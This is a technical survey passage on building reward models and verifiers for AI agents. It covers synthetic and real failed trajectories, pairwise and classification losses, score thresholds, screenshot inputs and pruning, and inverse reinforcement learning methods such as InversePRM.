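Singhi and colleagues have a model write a complete failed trajectory, including the agent's reasoning. They study embodied agents, which act in simulated homes with commands such as picking up an apple or going to a table. Their verifier scores one proposed action at a time, so it is related to the reward models for web and desktop agents.

They gave OpenAI's o3 model about 4,500 successful trajectories from one household benchmark, LangR, and 6,500 from another, ALFRED, and asked for one failed counterpart to each. The prompt tells o3 to keep the instruction and make realistic mistakes, and it lists several kinds:

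- handling the wrong object, preferably one close to the right object
- skipping a precondition, such as opening the microwave before putting food in
- doing the steps in the wrong order
- completing only part of the instruction

The mistake has to begin in the agent's reasoning, and the agent must seem unaware of it. For the speakers, a model might write an attempt in which the agent takes 6 watts to be a minimum, searches for something more powerful, and buys the 20-watt pair, believing it exceeds the requirement. Each step follows from the misreading, as it would in a real misunderstanding. An edited trajectory, by contrast, may switch to the wrong product halfway through for no reason.

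o3 also explains and labels every action as correct or incorrect. Since it planted the main error, its label for that error is probably reliable. The surrounding steps are harder to label. In one example, the agent has to move a cleanser but plans to fetch a bowl, and o3 marks its walk to the kitchen counter as correct because the cleanser might be there too. In another, the agent carries a wine bottle instead of a vase and looks for a table. o3 marks this as incorrect, although the vase also had to go on a table.

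Singhi and colleagues prompt o3 to imagine the mistakes and do not describe running them in the simulator. In one case, o3 explains that picking up a baseball bat would fail because there is no bat in the room, but nobody tested this. Imagined consequences are acceptable when actions are few and simple. To write a shopping trajectory, however, o3 would have to invent search results, prices and product pages, and any that looked unlike the real shop's would identify the trajectory as a failure.

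The written reasoning can also reveal the error. The agent with the wine bottle reasons that "a wine bottle can double as a vase", which is enough to reject its action without looking at the room. Singhi and colleagues also trained a verifier without images. Agents using it completed as many LangR tasks as agents using the full verifier (71%) and slightly fewer ALFRED tasks (47.5% against 49%). They suggest this is because the reasoning already describes the scene, but the result would be the same if the verifier had learned to spot suspicious reasoning. Either way, it would have trouble with the agent that bought the 20-watt speakers, because that agent wrote that the product meets the power requirement.

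Even so, the verifier learned something about real mistakes from the invented failures. The LangR agent completed 65% of its tasks without a verifier, 64% when an untrained model of the same size chose among its proposed actions, and 71% when the verifier trained on o3's invented failures did the choosing.

### Using real failures

Failed attempts by real agents contain the errors that the reward model will have to detect in use, and they have no artificial joins or invented screens. But the record doesn't label them as failures. A shopping agent might find the right speakers, close a pop-up window and then wrongly report that it has placed the order.

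Environment checkers decide which trajectories in the OSWorld part of ExeVR-53k count as failures. This limits the real failures to tasks that have a checker, and the reward model also learns the checkers' mistakes. Dong and colleagues' audit found that 8 of 57 OSWorld trajectories labelled as failures were valid successes. If the same share held in ExeVR-53k, more than 2,000 of its 15,600 real failures would have the wrong label, but the audit used other trajectories, so the true number could be quite different.

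Xiao and colleagues judge single steps by sampling actions from an agent and comparing each with the action recorded in a human demonstration. A sampled action counts as correct only if it is of the same type, any click lands on the same element, and any typed text has the same meaning. This rule takes little compute and needs no checker, but it penalizes valid alternatives. For example, if the demonstrator opened the right speaker listing directly, an agent that first sorted the speakers by price would fail the comparison.

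They later add 59,000 samples from an agent exploring live applications. To label the steps of a failed attempt, they try five continuations from each step and count the step as correct if any continuation completes the task. This gives credit to unusual routes. But the reward model itself classifies attempts as successes or failures, so its errors can become training labels in the next round.

A panel of judges can score trajectories for tasks that have neither a checker nor a demonstration. About 70% of the trajectories in Plan-RewardBench are ordinary agent attempts. Three language models score each of these from 1 to 5, and the median is used. A case goes to further review if the scores differ by two or more points, there is a tie, or the warnings about serious errors conflict. Wang and colleagues discard cases that remain unclear. Another judge then compares the two trajectories in each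 pair directly. The judges are different models from the agents, so no model scores its own trajectories.

Two people also judged which trajectory was better in each of 291 pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusals of unsafe requests, where 1 would be perfect. This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't measure how often the panel was right.

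A reward model can also learn shortcuts from real failures. Strong agents succeed more often, so the model may learn to recognize their habits. Song and colleagues used 30 agents partly to prevent this. With dozens of attempts at each OSWorld task, a model could also learn which tasks agents nearly always fail and reject new attempts at them after reading only the instruction.

Another likely shortcut is to treat an attempt that contains mistakes as a failure. Song and colleagues report that their model struggles with long attempts in which the agent makes several mistakes before it succeeds, such as clicking on neighbouring spreadsheet cells before the right one. They attribute this to training on compact videos labelled only as successes or failures. Failed attempts probably contain more of these mistakes than successful ones, so the mistakes would be a useful but unreliable cue. A shopping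 agent that opened three wrong listings and then bought the right speakers could lose its reward for the same reason.

### Wrong products and unfinished purchases

An agent can fail the speaker task by buying the wrong product or by announcing a purchase it has not completed. Most methods produce many more failures of the first kind.

| Method | Wrong product | Premature claim of completion |
|---|---|---|
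| Editing actions with a language model | Swap one listing for another | Only if the model happens to remove the ending |
| Cutting or splicing trajectories | Insert steps from another task | Stop early and treat the task as finished |
| Changing the instruction | Ask for a different product | Only if the new instruction asks for something extra |
| Writing the whole failure | Have the agent misread the request | Possible, if the prompt asks for partial completion |
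| Collecting real attempts | As often as agents do it | As often as agents do it, if the verdict catches it |

A wrong product is easy to synthesize because it takes one substitution, in either the trajectory or the instruction. A premature claim of completion is harder because part of the task must be left undone. Demonstrations run to completion, so pairing one with a new instruction usually produces a finished trajectory for the wrong task. To make the speaker purchase look unfinished, GPT-5.2 would have to add a requirement to the instruction, such as saving the receipt. The reference step would then fall at the very end.

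The household verifier has a similar gap. o3's list of mistakes includes partial completion, but neither benchmark lists a command for declaring the task done. If an agent moves the plum and forgets the plate, every action it took may be correct, so a verifier that judges actions one at a time may have nothing to mark as wrong.

Xiao and colleagues address this by making "task completion" an action that the reward model evaluates. A trajectory that stops early and then declares completion becomes a negative example. Many of these are probably easy to recognize as failures, since a cut in the middle of a purchase leaves the agent on a page of search results. The trajectories that reward models misjudge look finished, like the one with the failed click on "Do Not Disturb". Cutting a demonstration short can't reproduce that failure, because the demonstrator's click worked. Such examples have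 to come from real attempts, labeled by something that can inspect the system.

Unfinished work is common enough that a set of failed trajectories should include it deliberately. In the complex planning tasks of Plan-RewardBench, partial completion and redundant tool calls are the most common faults among the rejected trajectories.

A reward model can misjudge purchases that meet only some of the conditions. In one case shown by Chen and colleagues, their reward model checked a product's price and size but missed a requirement about fluoride in the description. They propose adding training data with more complex and detailed conditions. ARMAP makes one failure for each success, and the wrong speakers in its example break only the power requirement. Separate failures with the wrong impedance, the wrong quantity and too high a price would train the model to check those conditions too.

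### What the experiments compare

These projects ran ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a system at a time, but none shows which kind of failure trains the best reward model. Chen and colleagues varied the model that generated the data, the training objective, the amount of data and the use of images. Song and colleagues varied the resolution and compression of the video, and Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of history given to the model. To compare kinds of failure directly, researchers could train a separate version of the same model on each kind, using equal numbers of examples, and test every version on the same real attempts.

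The closest experiment is by Singhi and colleagues, who replaced o3 with a much cheaper model to write the failed trajectories. The LangR agent's success rate fell from 71% to 69%, still above the 65% it reached without a verifier. At least for simple household commands, having failures to learn from seems to matter more than the quality of the model that writes them.

Xiao and colleagues' reward model improved from 68.2% to 79.6% at judging steps over three rounds that added data from live exploration. Real failures may have contributed to this improvement, but the rounds also increased the amount of data and the difficulty of the tasks.

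The tests often favour the method that produced the training data. Of the 450 failed trajectories in Xiao and colleagues' outcome test, 400 were made by the same cutting and splicing as the training failures and only 50 were real, so a high score partly reflects how well the model recognizes those edits. Song and colleagues report results separately for each source of trajectories. Their model beat every prompted judge on the parts built from demonstrations, where the failures are presumably demonstrations paired with false instructions. On real OSWorld attempts, however, it was right 82.5% of the time, while Seed-2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model without this training, was right 85.1% of the time. The difference is about five trajectories, and the attempts cover only ten tasks, so the result does not establish which model judges real failures better.

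## Training the scorer: losses, inputs and thresholds

Developers build a reward model by training a pretrained language or vision-language model on successful and failed trajectories. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its scores fit the training labels. The loss determines whether a score means anything by itself or only in comparison with other scores, and the input determines which facts the score can depend on.

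### Pairwise and classification losses

The pairwise loss compares a success h⁺ with a failure h⁻ for the same instruction *x*. It uses the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻))

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which σ of the difference in scores is the probability that the first item beats the second. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to buying the 6-watt speakers and 0.5 to buying the 20-watt pair. The probability is then σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training pushes the scores apart in proportion to one minus the probability of the correct ranking, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence.

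The classification loss treats each trajectory separately. It takes p = σ(R(x, h)) as the probability of success and charges

−log p for a success, and −log(1 − p) for a failure.

For the same two scores, *p* is 0.88 for the correct purchase and 0.62 for the wrong one, which gives losses of 0.13 and 0.97. The classification loss for the wrong purchase is large because the model still gives it a 62% chance of being a success, even though the pairwise loss was small because the scores were in the right order.

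The pairwise loss needs a successful and a failed trajectory for each instruction, whereas classification can also use a demonstration without a failed counterpart. ARMAP's data suit the pairwise loss because they contain one failed trajectory for every successful one.

### A ranking without a threshold

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores. If a model adds a constant c(x) to every score for an instruction, the constant cancels:

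(R(x, h⁺) + c(x)) − (R(x, h⁻) + c(x)) = R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻)

The constant can be different for every instruction. Here are three versions of the speaker scores that fit the training pair equally well, with the verdicts that a threshold of zero would give:

| Constant added | Correct purchase | Wrong purchase | Pairwise loss | Verdicts at a threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | Accepts both |
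| −1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.20 | Accepts only the correct purchase |
| −3 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 0.20 | Rejects both |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves this result for reward models in general and warns against treating their raw scores as absolute measurements. Because one network produces all the scores, the constants for similar tasks may stay close in practice, but the pairwise loss does not enforce this.

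Filtering needs the same threshold for all tasks. If scores for speaker tasks run three points higher than those for headphone tasks, a single threshold could keep failed speaker purchases and discard successful headphone purchases.

One of the methods that Chen and colleagues combine with ARMAP is Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its last attempt in writing and tries again, up to ten times. The agent stops once the reward exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for different tasks and agent models.

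Comparing attempts at the same task requires no threshold. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which attempt best-of-N selection picks. The constant also cancels out in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at one task and rewards each by how far its score is above or below the group's average. Wan and colleagues use this property in SeekJudge, where a language model rates each trajectory on seven scales and a small statistical model combines the ratings into one score. For reinforcement learning, they drop the two scales that describe only the task, such as whether its goal is achievable, because those ratings should be the same for every attempt in a group.

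### Putting scores on a common scale

Wan and colleagues needed a threshold to judge single trajectories. They fitted the combined score to labeled trajectories from three benchmarks, took the cut-off that best separated successes from failures (0.374 on a scale from 0 to 1), and used it everywhere. Because the fit included the benchmarks they report on, they repeated it so that each trajectory was judged using a fit that excluded it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than a point on two benchmarks and rose by 1.6 points on the third.

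*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly recommends adding a separate calibration layer to any model trained on pairs, to convert its scores into probabilities. This layer needs labeled trajectories from many tasks. If it receives only the score, it can correct a constant shared by all tasks but not one that varies by task.

Another remedy is to compare trajectories across tasks during training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that neither loss requires both items in a comparison to share a prompt. For agents, a pair could combine a success at buying speakers with a failure at buying headphones:

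R(x, h⁺) > R(x′, h′⁻)

Raising every headphone score by three points could now violate the inequality. With enough such pairs, the scores of different tasks would settle on roughly the same scale, and a few labeled examples could set the one overall constant that remains. The pairs suggested earlier for removing shortcuts would also help, because they compare the same trajectory's scores under a true and a false instruction.

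Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, avoid a universal threshold by giving their model, Precog-RM, a few labeled attempts at the task in question. The model turns each attempt into a vector *z* and averages the vectors of the successes and of the failures, which gives two reference points, c⁺ and c⁻. A new attempt is more likely to be a success the closer it lies to c⁺. With *d* for distance,

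P(success) = σ(d(z, c⁻) − d(z, c⁺))

On tasks outside its training set, a version trained on attempts by three agents ranked a random success above a random failure 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent. It used four successes and four failures as references. This result measures ranking, so it does not show that the 50% mark is in the right place. The labels came from benchmark checkers. For a task without a checker, someone would have to judge eight attempts before the model could score the ninth, and four of the eight would have to be successes. This could be worthwhile for a task that an agent will attempt hundreds of times, but not for a one-off request.

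### ARMAP's comparison of the two losses

Chen and colleagues trained ARMAP's reward model with each loss and used both versions to choose among attempts on ScienceWorld. The table shows scores on the benchmark's seen and unseen test sets. In a "sampling" attempt, the agent chooses its actions with some randomness. In a "greedy" attempt, it always takes its most probable action.

| Agent | Sampling | Greedy | Best-of-N, classification | Best-of-N, pairwise |
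|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 53.9 / 50.6 | 57.2 / 55.1 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 57.3 / 57.0 |
| Llama 8B | 24.5 / 20.6 | 29.9 / 23.8 | 27.5 / 22.2 | 35.7 / 28.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 / 17.1 | 21.1 / 19.6 | 19.1 / 17.3 | 24.5 / 21.1 |
| Phi 3.8B | 10.0 / 7.6 | 9.5 / 6.5 | 17.7 / 13.7 | 20.0 / 17.0 |

Pairwise training scored best in every row, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it captures finer differences between trajectories. The Llama 70B result suggests that the classification model also had another problem. Choosing at random among sampled attempts should score about the same as sampling, which scored 53.9 on the seen tasks. The classification model scored 47.2, so it seems to have preferred the worse attempts, which learning less would not explain. It may have picked up a shortcut that works against strong agents, but there is no direct evidence of one in the experiment.

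Best-of-N also suits the pairwise loss because it needs no threshold. With Reflexion, which does use one, the gap for Llama 70B was much smaller (59.0 against 57.0 on seen tasks and 56.7 against 55.4 on unseen ones). But even with Reflexion, setting thresholds separately removed much of the pairwise model's disadvantage. A test with one threshold for all tasks would show whether classification has the advantage its loss suggests.

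The amount of training data mattered most for the strongest agent. With a fifth of the ScienceWorld pairs, the Llama 70B agent's best-of-N score on seen tasks fell from 57.3 to 52.1, and with a twenty-fifth it fell to 50.6. Both are below the 57.2 that the agent scored with a single greedy attempt. The Phi agent still gained from the smallest dataset, scoring 13.9 against 9.5. Chen and colleagues' claim that their method works well with very little data is true only for agents whose own choices are poor.

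The choice of pretrained model, or backbone, had an even larger effect. ARMAP uses the 3-billion-parameter version of VILA, an open vision-language model. Switching to the 13-billion-parameter version raised the Llama 70B agent's score on seen tasks from 57.3 to 61.2, but the Llama 8B and Phi agents scored slightly lower. LLaVA, an older model of the same size, reduced the Llama 70B agent's score to 44.3. Chen and colleagues attribute VILA's advantage to training on text interleaved with images. But ScienceWorld is entirely text, so the advantage there may have more to do with how well each model handles language.

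On WebShop, removing the screenshots lowered the Llama 70B agent's best-of-N score only from 62.0 to 61.6 and the Mistral agent's from 54.4 to 51.3. WebShop also supplies each page as text, including the price and the product's title, so this result is weak evidence about desktop programs, where the screen may be the only record.

### A score or a written verdict

ARMAP's reward model has a scalar head, an added layer that maps the backbone's final internal state to a single number. The model processes the trajectory once and generates no text. Other reward models generate a verdict in words, sometimes after an explanation. An explanation takes longer to produce, but it lets the model check the conditions one at a time, and developers can read it to find out why the model accepted a bad trajectory.

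In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train their reward model, OS-Shepherd, to write out its reasoning. Strong prompted models judged trajectories from several kinds of software, and the team kept the roughly 85% on which nearly all the judges agreed. Each training example contains a judge's reasoning and verdict, so OS-Shepherd learns from other models' opinions rather than from demonstrations.

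The same team tested whether more reasoning improves prompted judges. It added a few points for the weakest and almost nothing for the strongest. Small reward models are more like the weak judges, so they may benefit, but testing this would require training the same model with and without reasoning. Song and colleagues trained their video model, ExeVRM, without long reasoning because more screens, higher resolution and longer explanations all use up the same memory.

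Written verdicts can vary between runs. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same input with some randomness, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed. Overall accuracy hardly moved because the changes cancelled out, but each changed verdict can still affect whether a particular trajectory enters a training set. A scalar head avoids this source of noise because it doesn't choose words at random.

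A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't distinguish between two attempts that both pass. Developers can ask for a rating instead, but models use rating scales poorly. When Sun and colleagues had judges grade successful trajectories on how well the actions matched the user's intent, the judges gave almost every attempt the top rating. Finer scores don't always help, either. In one reinforcement-learning test by Wan and colleagues, an agent completed 35.9% of test tasks after training on SeekJudge's yes-or-no verdicts and 33.6% after training on its continuous score. Repeated runs varied by about two points, so the difference could be chance.

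### Screens, actions and the agent's own account

A reward model could read only the last screen, every screen, the list of actions, the agent's written reasoning, or some combination. The last screen is enough to judge some tasks, such as opening a particular page, but not a task like buying speakers of a given wattage when the wattage appeared three screens earlier and the order confirmation omits it.

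Song and colleagues argue for reading every screen as a video. Their comparison on recordings of people using Ubuntu looks like strong support:

| Judge | What it reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-VL 8B | Last screen and a short list of actions | 55.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL 8B | First and last screens, actions and reasoning | 58.5% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL 8B | All screens at low resolution | 48.5% |
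| Untrained Qwen3-VL 8B | Video at higher resolution | 69.0% |
| ExeVRM, trained from Qwen3-VL 8B | Video at higher resolution | 84.0% |

The prompts also differed between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the input. The untrained model did better with video than with one or two screens, and training added another 15 points. On the Mac and Windows recordings, the untrained model scored higher with the first and last screens (78.2%) than with video (66.5%). These scores are hard to compare because the precision and recall reported with them imply that about three quarters of the trajectories were successes in the first test, but only half in the second.

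Prompted judges seem to rely more on text than on screens. In Sun and colleagues' standard setting, judges read the last five screens and the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. Varying the number of screens from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and by several times as much on websites, where the words an agent types often show what it was trying to do. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

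Gill and colleagues used a different method and found much the same for tool-using agents. They fitted simple classifiers to repeated attempts at a single task and measured how often these ranked a success above a failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On customer-service tasks attempted by one agent, classifiers scored 0.910 using the actions and observations, 0.886 using only the agent's reasoning, and 0.906 using all three. The reasoning helped predict success but added nothing useful to the actions and observations. Only one of their three agents exposed its reasoning, so the result covers a single model and benchmark.

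Given these results, it seems reasonable to leave the agent's reasoning out of the input. The reasoning adds little to accuracy, and it is where a mistaken agent claims to have succeeded, as the buyer of the 20-watt speakers did. Sun and colleagues think judges so often accept unfinished work because they rely on the agent's account. The input still needs the agent's final answer, because for many requests that answer is the outcome. ExeVRM reads only screens, so unless the answer appears on the screen, it cannot tell whether an agent that opened the right page gave the user the right number.

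### When extra screens do harm

A judge that reads more screenshots is more likely to see the decisive one, but it also has more screenshots to confuse with it. To separate these effects, Wan and colleagues took 123 trajectories whose outcome a single screenshot could settle. They always showed the judge that screenshot, then added others from the same trajectory. The judge was CUAJudge, an existing method that reads many images at once, running on Qwen3-VL 8B.

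The judge's F1 score fell from 68 to 61 as the number of images grew. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge was accepting more failures. When Wan and colleagues instead added noise images of the same length, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. The drop therefore came from the content of the extra screens, not the length of the input. Plausibly, this is because many screens in a trajectory look like progress. A judge shown the right search results and several suitable speakers may miss the one page showing that the agent bought something else.

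This does not contradict Sun and colleagues' flat results with one to sixteen screens. In their test, an extra screen could provide missing evidence as well as distract the judges, who also had a written history. Wan and colleagues tested only one judge, which was not trained for this task, so a reward model trained on long recordings may be less vulnerable.

SeekJudge's design follows from the test. One component describes in a few lines how each step changed the screen, and another identifies the element that each click hit. Their outputs form a text timeline. A third component reads the timeline, picks a screenshot that might determine the verdict, and sends only that screenshot, with a question about it, to a fourth. For the speakers, the question might be what wattage the selected listing shows. This exchange can run for up to eight rounds.

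With large models in these roles, SeekJudge reached an F1 of 74.9 on its developers' benchmark. Removing the rounds of questions lowered this to 72.6, and also removing the descriptions of each step lowered it to 67.1. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) describes a simpler evaluator, CRATE, which writes a short account of what each action changed, then compares these accounts and the final screenshot with the conditions of the task. Both designs depend on the written description. If it omits a small warning on the screen, nothing in the text prompts the component that reads only text to have the screen checked again.

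### Pruning redundant parts of the screen

Song and colleagues keep all the screens and discard parts of each one. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents them as tokens, about 880 per screen for ExeVRM. Processing every screen of a long recording at 720p required more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one of their processors. Much of this input is wallpaper, toolbars and other areas that hardly change.

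Spatial pruning removes large uniform areas within a screen. It links neighboring patches whose features differ by less than 0.3, then drops any linked group of more than 40 patches. This removes an empty desktop background but usually keeps a button or a line of text, because these contrast with their surroundings.

Temporal pruning removes what stays the same from one screen to the next. For each position *i*, it stores a reference token v_ref, which comes from the first screen. It drops the token at time *t* if

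cos(v_ref, vᵢ(t)) > 0.9999

where cos measures the similarity of two vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. If the new token differs more than that, the model keeps it, and it becomes the new reference. A menu that opens, stays open for five screens and closes therefore contributes tokens when it opens and when it closes. With both methods in use, a token has to survive both tests.

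Song and colleagues compared the methods on the 4-billion-parameter version of ExeVRM. Memory and time are for training on 50 screens.

| Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360p, no pruning | 79.3% | 80.6% | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 720p, spatial pruning only | 77.6% | 81.7% | 72.6% | 56 GiB | 6.2 s |
| 720p, temporal pruning only | 80.3% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 68 GiB | 7.8 s |
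| 720p, both | 80.1% | 79.2% | 82.5% | 49.5 GiB | 5.8 s |

Spatial pruning alone did worse than lowering the resolution, probably because it sometimes removes small details that determine the outcome. Combining spatial and temporal pruning saved the most memory and barely reduced accuracy. Compared with temporal pruning alone, the combination raised recall but lowered precision by two points, which is a drawback if the model will filter training data.

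The higher resolution raised this smaller model's accuracy by less than one point, or about six of the 789 test trajectories. The 8-billion-parameter version improved more, from 81.5% to 84.7%. Larger models may make better use of fine detail, though each figure seems to come from a single training run.

Pruning could also hide failures in which nothing happened. If clicking a switch has no effect, the evidence is a later, identical view of the switch, which temporal pruning removes. The model can still infer the failure from the absence of a new token, but that is harder than seeing the switch in the wrong position. Likewise, spatial pruning can remove the blank page left when an agent fails to write a letter. The average accuracy in these ablations doesn't show how often either happens, but testing the model on unfinished tasks with and without pruning would.

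## Learning the reward by comparing experts with the agent itself

A reward model trained on a fixed set of failures doesn't learn about mistakes the agent starts making later. The direct form of inverse reinforcement learning instead trains the reward model with expert trajectories as positives and the agent's latest attempts as negatives, alternating between updates to the reward model and the policy. This requires demonstrations and a working environment, but no checker or invented failures.

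### The discriminator

The usual starting point is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method from 2016. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes it as a game between a policy that imitates the expert and a discriminator that learns to tell the two apart. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted it to agents that follow instructions. Their discriminator D reads the instruction *x* and the whole trajectory *h*, and returns the probability that *h* came from the expert. Training minimizes

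L = −E_expert[log D(x, h)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(x, h))]

where E is an average over the demonstrations or over the agent's attempts. This is the ordinary classification loss, except that the negatives include everything the agent did, good or bad. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks.
2. The discriminator trains on these attempts and the demonstrations.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the attempts with high D more likely.

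Suppose that, for one instruction, the expert produces trajectory *h* with probability p_E and the agent produces it with probability p_A. With equal numbers of examples from each, *h* contributes −p_E log D − p_A log(1 − D) to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible output:

D*(x, h) = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

A trajectory that the expert produces three times as often as the agent scores 0.75. If the agent behaves exactly like the expert, every trajectory scores 0.5, so all attempts earn the same reward and training no longer favors any of them.

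In practice the signal becomes noisy as well as weak. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports unstable training and attributes it to a discriminator that can only guess, which gives the policy random rewards.

A discriminator that is right half the time may also just be bad. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore counts falling accuracy as progress only if task success also rises. In some of the paper's runs, the learned reward rose but task success did not. Without a checker, developers would need people to notice this.

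### InversePRM

The best-documented test with a language-model agent is InversePRM, which Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, designed for tasks that have demonstrations but no outcome reward. Its objective is

min over π, max over r: E_expert[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)]

Here *s* is the history of observations and actions, *a* is the next action, and *r* is the reward for that step. Maximizing over *r* finds a reward under which the expert outscores the agent, and minimizing over the policy π changes the agent to reduce the difference in their scores. In each round, the reward has to separate the expert from all earlier versions of the agent.

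A useful action, such as opening a cabinet, may pay off only several steps later. The policy therefore needs Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from that action onwards. Learning *r* first and then estimating Q would add a second training loop to every round, so InversePRM expresses *r* through Q:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

where *s′* is the history after the action, *a′* is what the current agent would do next, and γ discounts later rewards. The value expected now, minus the value expected from the next step on, is what this step earned. With Δ for this difference, the reward model minimizes

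L = −E_expert[log σ(Δ)] − E_agent[log(1 − σ(Δ))]

The paper prints a plus sign before the second average, which must be a mistake, because minimizing the formula as printed would raise the scores of the agent's own steps. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to choose actions with high Q and penalizes it for moving far from its previous version.

Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, where a typical goal is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet within 30 actions. The learning agent was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The 10,000 demonstrations came from LEAP, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with feedback from GPT-4o, so the experiment shows learning from a stronger agent, not from people. The test used 134 games outside the training distribution.

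| Agent | What it learned from | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Earlier imitation training | 64.9% |
| Imitation | LEAP demonstrations | 63.4% |
| AgentPRM, rounds 1 and 2 | The game's verdicts on success | 73.9%, 85.8% |
| InversePRM, rounds 1 and 2 | LEAP demonstrations and its own attempts | 82.8%, 86.6% |
| LEAP | | 91.0% |

Choudhury thinks imitation did so poorly because an agent trained that way cannot recover once it leaves the expert's path. InversePRM was ahead of AgentPRM, a companion method that does use outcome rewards, by twelve games after one round but by only one game after two, so its advantage is faster learning. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the paper gives 70,000 rollouts for AgentPRM in this comparison but 10,000 per round where it first reports the same success rates.

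The average also obscures the agent's weakness on the 17 games that involve two objects. The agent solved 6 of them at the start, 6 after the first round and 11 after the second, while LEAP solved 16.

Comparable experiments on websites, desktop programs or code are hard to find. Later adversarial work with language models mostly concerns questions with a single written answer, and some of it depends on a checker. In *AIRL-S* (2025), for example, the positive examples can be the model's own attempts that reached the correct answer. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) notes that in RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, and similar methods, the discriminator replaces the checker entirely.

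Two papers take related but different approaches to tool use. *On Learning to Think with Action Process Reward Models* starts from recorded actions without any reasoning and rewards the agent for writing thoughts that make the next recorded action more likely. On text games and tool-calling benchmarks, this matched or beat imitation of full reasoning traces. The method uses no discriminator, so it never labels an agent's success as a failure, but it also doesn't reward routes that nobody recorded. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses synthetic arithmetic tasks with five demonstrators, each competent with only one of five tools, so a discriminator that treated all five as experts would also learn to reward their errors.

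### Successes labeled as failures

The discriminator's labels indicate whether the expert or the agent acted, not whether the task was done. Suppose researchers have 100 expert demonstrations of the speaker purchase and 100 attempts by the agent, 30 of which succeed. The expert always finds the speakers through the search box. The agent uses the search box in 10 of its successes and the category menu in the other 20, and its 70 failures are split evenly between the two routes. All 100 of the agent's attempts are labeled negative, so 30% of the negative labels are wrong as labels of task success.

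For any group of trajectories that the discriminator can't tell apart, the best score is the expert's share of the group. The scores therefore depend on what the discriminator has learned to notice:

| Agent's attempts | Number | Notices the product only | Notices product and route | Notices the route only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right speakers, search box | 10 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Right speakers, menu | 20 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
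| Wrong speakers, search box | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Wrong speakers, menu | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the discriminator uses only the product, the wrong labels do little harm. They lower the score of a success to 100/130, or 0.77, but every success still outranks every failure. However, using the route as well cuts the total loss over the 200 trajectories from 70 to 34, so training favours a discriminator that uses both. It scores the 20 correct purchases through the menu no higher than purchases of the wrong speakers, so reinforcement learning would steer the agent away from a good route. A discriminator that uses only the route is even worse, because it ranks wrong purchases through the search box above correct ones through the menu.

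Demonstrations that cover both routes would help, although *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* lists difficulty with experts who use several strategies as a weakness of GAIL itself. Differences in writing style can have the same effect as differences in route. Fanconi and colleagues warn that a discriminator trained simply to tell expert text from agent text learns to recognize style instead of quality.

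Żołna and colleagues measured the harm from counting the agent's successful attempts as negatives in BabyAI, a small grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They used the environment's true reward only to remove successful attempts from the negatives. With about 2,000 demonstrations, this raised success on that type of task from 52.3% to 99.5%. Their agents were small networks trained from scratch, but the cause of the improvement is clear because only the set of negatives changed.

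InversePRM was affected much less. Its starting agent completed 64.9% of the test games, and if it did about as well on the training games, nearly two thirds of the first negative trajectories were successes. The first round still raised success by 18 points, possibly because ALFWorld offers few routes to a goal, so the agent's good steps look much like the expert's. On a website with menus, filters and several search pages, a discriminator can use far more differences to tell the agent's good steps from the expert's.

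### Relabeling, old attempts and regularization

The filter in BabyAI needs the missing reward, so Żołna and colleagues also tried pairing each of the agent's trajectories with a different, randomly chosen instruction before using it as a negative. On the same tasks with the same 2,000 demonstrations, this alone gave 90.3%. Adding a second discriminator, trained to tell finished demonstrations from ones cut short, raised the result to 98.9%.

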